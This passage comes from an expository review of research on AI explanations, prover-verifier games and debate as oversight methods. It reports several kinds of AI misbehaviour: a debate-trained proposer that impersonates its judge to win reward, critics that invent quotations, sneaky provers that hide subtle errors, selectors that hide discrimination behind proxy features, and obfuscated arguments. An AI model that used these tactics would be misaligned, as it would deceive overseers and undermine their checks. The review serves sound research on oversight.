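*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which contains this example, defines two measures of such failures. Let $C$ be the set of follow-up questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. Write $h(x)$ for the answer the reader infers to question $x$, and $o(x)$ for the model's actual answer. Then

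$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C \text{ with } h(x) = o(x)}{\text{number of questions in } C}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of questions in } C$$

where similarity can be, for example, the proportion of words that two questions share. "It uses income" is very general because it lets a reader predict every kind of application, and its precision is 95%. "It approves nurses from Leeds who earn over £60,000" could have perfect precision but very low generality.

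The researchers recruited online workers who had passed a qualifying test and told them to infer only what followed from the explanation, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. Precision on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations that covered more varied questions were neither more nor less precise.

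Other workers rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Among the four explanations compared for each question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38, so they were responding to something in the text. Each explanation's precision was estimated from only a few follow-up questions, and that noise would weaken any correlation, but a strong relationship should still have been visible. Rewarding plausibility would therefore have done very little to favour the more precise explanations.

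That experiment didn't test people without explanations, but one that Hong and Roth published in January 2026 did. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers in 700, which could easily be chance. One participant saw an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, took this to mean that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

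Model judges gained far more than people did from the same kind of explanation, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may come from answering more often, since the judges could decline to guess. The judges' gains are a poor guide to what people learn, because a judge matched the person's prediction on only about 60% of the questions people had answered, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that models can score above 0.7 with no explanation.

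Newer models seem to explain themselves somewhat better. Mayne and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Frontier models' explanations misled all five language models that read them about 7% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% for the two smallest open models. Beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better. People may not have gained as much, because the tests had no human readers.

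Mayne and colleagues also found that, for predictions of people's income, changing someone's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made no difference. An auditor who looked for race and gender in explanations, as the law students did, would miss most of these failures.

### Feeling informed

The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident without becoming much better at predicting GPT-4. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people directly whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each condition. They were given eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants couldn't solve, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them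 wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| R1's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
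| A case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People found the argument for R1's answer most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached it, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards, independently of R1's reasoning. They found R1's own reasoning least helpful.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the written reasoning and the one-sided case persuade without informing. Their figures are more encouraging than that, since the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences, including the apparent benefit of hearing both sides, could be due to chance.

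Helpfulness ratings did not reliably predict how well people judged. Participants who found R1's reasoning helpful accepted its answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful judged correctly 66.7% of the time. The pattern reversed with the one-sided case, where participants who found it helpful were right 59.6% of the time and those who found it unhelpful were right 50.0% of the time. Rewarding an explainer for helpfulness ratings could therefore make readers' judgments better or worse, depending on the kind of text it wrote.

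### Brief encounters with ready-made explanations

Most of these participants were paid online workers who spent a few minutes on each item and had never seen the model before. An auditor who works with one explainer for months could learn which of its statements to trust. The law students knew more about bail than a typical online worker and could take as long as they liked, but they gave only one yes-or-no verdict on one set of rules. None of these experiments tested whether readers improve with practice and feedback, the conditions under which they should do best according to persuasion theory.

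In several of the experiments, the researchers made the explanations misleading on purpose, so the results don't show how often training would produce such explanations. Ajwani and colleagues told models to defend wrong answers, and Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because" for true headlines.

The bail study comes closest to training, because an algorithm searched for rules that were easy to read, matched the model and included the facts that the students wanted. The researchers had to forbid race and gender explicitly, but a reward based on the students' trust would have pushed the search in the same direction. Rewarded only for agreement with the model, an explainer would prefer explanation 2, which includes race and gender and scores 98.9%, to explanation 3, which hides them and scores 98.2%. If the developer adds the students' trust to the reward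 with weight $w$, explanation 3 wins whenever

$$w\,(0.88 - 0.10) > 0.989 - 0.982$$

or when $w$ is above about 0.009. Giving trust a hundredth of the weight of agreement would be enough.

### Choosing what to reward

Rewarding an explainer for how accurately people make predictions is safer than rewarding it for how well they feel they understand. If Hong and Roth had been training an explainer on their volunteers' confidence, the rise from 3.21 to 4.38 would have earned it a large reward. A reward for accurate predictions would have given the explanations almost no credit, because they barely improved the volunteers' accuracy.

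Asking readers for probabilities and scoring them by squared error would be safer still. Suppose the volunteers' confidence in their predictions had risen from 65% to 90% while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average squared error would have risen from 0.24 to 0.30, so the explainer would have earned less reward for making them overconfident.

The drawback is that detecting a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 9,000 predictions for each of the two explanations being compared. Detecting the difference in confidence would take only about a dozen ratings for each, if ratings typically vary by about one point. Developers will therefore be tempted to collect ratings instead, or to replace people with machine readers.

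The choice of test cases matters as much here as it did for the postcode rule. Readers who applied explanation 3 correctly would predict 98.2% of the bail model's decisions but still believe it ignored race, unless the developer also tested them on pairs of defendants who differ only in race.

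## Training experiments that add an opponent or a verifier

Five of the six law students who could question the bail model refused to trust it. Most readers don't know which questions to ask, so a developer might train a second model to challenge the explainer for them. In economic theory, a rival with the opposite interest can force a persuader to reveal everything if the rival can find what the persuader hides. Experiments with trained rivals show when this works and what else the rivals learn.

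### An adversary that breaks private codes

In the film-review example, the component that picked words could use innocent-looking words to pass a verdict to the classifier. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trick with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both. If one component shows the classifier a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, the classifier labels every picture correctly, even though neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island.

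To fix this, they add an adversary. A cooperative selector, Merlin, picks a small part of the input that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the right class. The adversary, Morgana, picks a part that should lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the part, and may answer "don't know". Once Arthur has learned the code, Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands, such as a sail.

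Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how informative Merlin's selections are. They measure this by *precision*, the chance that another input containing the selected part belongs to the same class. A patch of sea has a precision of 50%. Write $\epsilon_c$ for how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selections, and $\epsilon_s$ for how often Morgana leads Arthur to the wrong class, taking the worse of the two classes each time. If the classes are equally common,

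$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s}, \qquad k = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

A developer can measure both error rates on test data. If both are 5% and $k$ is 1, precision is at least 90%.

The assumptions are in $k$, which depends on two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use one of Merlin's selections. If Morgana succeeds half as often, $k$ doubles. The second, $\kappa$, measures a kind of correlation in the data that lets Merlin signal the class with features that are uninformative individually. In the paper's example, one class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of six fruits, while the other has six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture of six fish. Each particular fish or fruit appears once in each class, so it gives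 no evidence of the class. Merlin can still signal the class by sending fish for one and fruit for the other, and Morgana can exploit this in only one picture out of seven. Here $\kappa$ is 6, which with 5% errors would lower the guaranteed precision from 90% to 71%. A Morgana half as successful as Merlin would lower it further, to 56%. Nobody can yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a complex dataset, so Wäldchen and colleagues assume it. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the lower bound they calculated.

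In another experiment, the researchers tried to make Merlin hide discrimination. They used census records to train the system to accept only men. Merlin sent Arthur one fact about each person and was penalized for sending the person's sex. When Arthur trained without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin sent the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped too.

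For that test, the researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex, and Merlin could have used them to signal a person's sex.

The guarantee comes closest of any formal result to proving that an explanation of a decision is informative, but it applies to a classifier that is trained within the game and decides from the selected part alone. The bank's loan model already exists and reads the whole application. An auditor could train Merlin, Morgana and a new Arthur using the loan model's past decisions as the classes. High precision would then show that the selected facts predict the loan model's decisions, but not that the model used those facts.

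### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a similar game to make written solutions easier to check. They first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

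The researchers then trained a *prover*, which writes solutions, against a *verifier* built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. The prover practises two roles. As the helpful prover, it gains from a correct solution that the verifier finds more convincing than average and loses from an equally convincing wrong one. For the sneaky prover, these rewards are reversed. In either role, a solution that is less convincing than average costs a fixed penalty.
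3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, join the verifier's examples. Both models then start again from their original versions.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones contained a single subtle one, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they found these as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover's were more often correct. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

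The training used no human judgments, so people benefited from the prover's training against a verifier model. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was a tenth of the usual size, training became unstable. The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was right. The verifier still became harder to fool, but another flawed pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy.

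The model trained to write readable solutions was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the task between a solver, trained only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in roughly the original way was right 22.3% of the time. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

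The translator resembles an explainer of a separate, frozen model. Kim and Lee call it "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's. A translator for the loan model could justify a refusal based on postcode with a clear argument about income and still count as faithful. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets people check the answer, whether or not it shows how the model reached it.

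The verifier has also faced only the tricks that training happened to produce. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, in which a fixed, hand-specified verifier questions a trained model about each answer and must resist every possible prover. This works only for claims precise enough for a program to check, and few descriptions of a model's reasoning are that precise.

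### When persuasive debaters help the judge

In a debate, the judge hears both sides of the same question. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the original proposal, lets each model choose what to argue, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A model can win by exposing a single flaw in its opponent's arguments. Training models to win is therefore meant to favour the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared persuasion with and without an opponent. The models could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and the researchers selected the models' arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate when two debaters defended different answers, but less accurate when a lone *consultant* argued for one answer. Accuracy fell with a consultant because persuasiveness increased more for consultants defending the wrong answer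 than for those defending the right one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later found that training the debaters, rather than only selecting among their arguments, also made the judge more accurate.

When debaters can read a story that the judge can't, they can help the judge by quoting it. The results are less consistent when the judge sees everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the improvement came from rejecting more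 of the wrong ones.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic didn't help. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

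In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on a judge's verdicts, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. The model played both the proposer, which solved hard maths problems, and the critic. A weaker Gemini model, which the researchers kept fixed, judged whether each answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's votes that said its answer was right, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

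Without a critic, the proposer learned to manipulate the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

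The critic was much less truthful than this result might suggest. Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the weaker judge, but the replies were aggressive too, with capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. So debate can produce better solutions even if the arguments are a poor source of information.

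*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used people as judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half the judges started with a mistaken view, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

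The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among model judges, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. On controversial claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that models playing particular kinds of people judged debates more accurately than people of those kinds did (78.5% versus 70.1%). Developers therefore can't assume that debates that help a model judge will also help people, or the reverse.

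### Arguments too tangled to fault

Debaters can also win by making the truth hard to find. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) showed that debaters have reasons to confuse the judge or stall even in a simple mathematical model of debate.

The problem is worst in *recursive* debates, where one side divides a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute, repeating this until they reach a claim the judge can check. Suppose an explainer claims that the loan model never infers an applicant's ethnicity. It divides this into 1,000 smaller claims, each stating that one part of the model contains no information about ethnicity. The opponent has good reason to believe one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and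 it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent, now called the estimator, give a probability for each of the smaller claims instead of attacking one. The prover must then pick a claim and state whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give every claim 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably find a probability that is off by more than a trivial amount. The estimator then wins without finding the flaw, because 1,000 claims at 99.9% leave room for one to be false and so don't establish that the model never works out ethnicity.

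Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. But an honest prover can also lose with a true argument. It can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. The argument about ethnicity is unstable even if every part of it is true, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% could take the conclusion from certain to false. By contrast, an argument that the model uses income, based on 1,000 re-run applications, would still hold despite a few mistakes. The protocol therefore seems better suited to claims about what a model does than to claims about what it *never* does, which auditors often want.

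This work is still mostly theoretical. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models to follow the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, the prover barely changed, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training. They did not test tangled arguments, and the result may not apply to larger models, since theirs had at most eight billion parameters and most of the debates were short.

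### When neither side knows the truth

Prover-verifier training uses the checkable answers to maths and programming problems to decide which solutions to reward, so training an explainer this way would also require answers that researchers can check. A developer could plant known rules in target models, or use claims that an experiment can settle, as Hase and Potts did with cues. The explainer's honesty would then have to carry over to rules that nobody planted. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of maths problems and didn't test whether legibility carries over to other subjects.

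Training with debate doesn't require known answers, which makes it more attractive for explaining a model's internals. But in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic helped only when it could classify solutions better than the judge could. If the explainer claims that an activation represents a plan to deceive, a critic that has seen only the text may know no more about the activation than the judge does. Its objections would then be guesses that the judge couldn't check.

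Developers could give both debaters tools to change the target model's internal state, and use software to confirm every experimental result the debaters cite. This would resemble debates about a story the judge can't read, in which debaters can quote the text to support their arguments. If the explainer cited only the experiments that supported its explanation, the critic could cite others, but only if it had chosen to run them.

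When no evidence can settle a question, debaters may appeal to the judge's opinions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they tended to choose the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their original position, but their arguments against it got higher ratings for quality, especially clarity and relevance. A developer who rewarded quality ratings could therefore favour arguments against the model's original position. If the auditor already believes that banks lend on income, the explainer and its critic could both score well by arguing about how the loan model uses income.

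Developers can also test whether a critic misses the same things as the explainer. They can plant a rule based on applicants' postcodes in a loan model, without disclosing it to either the explainer or the critic, and count how often the critic identifies it. They should run the same test on the explainer alone, because a critic adds nothing if it identifies the rule only when the explainer has already mentioned it.
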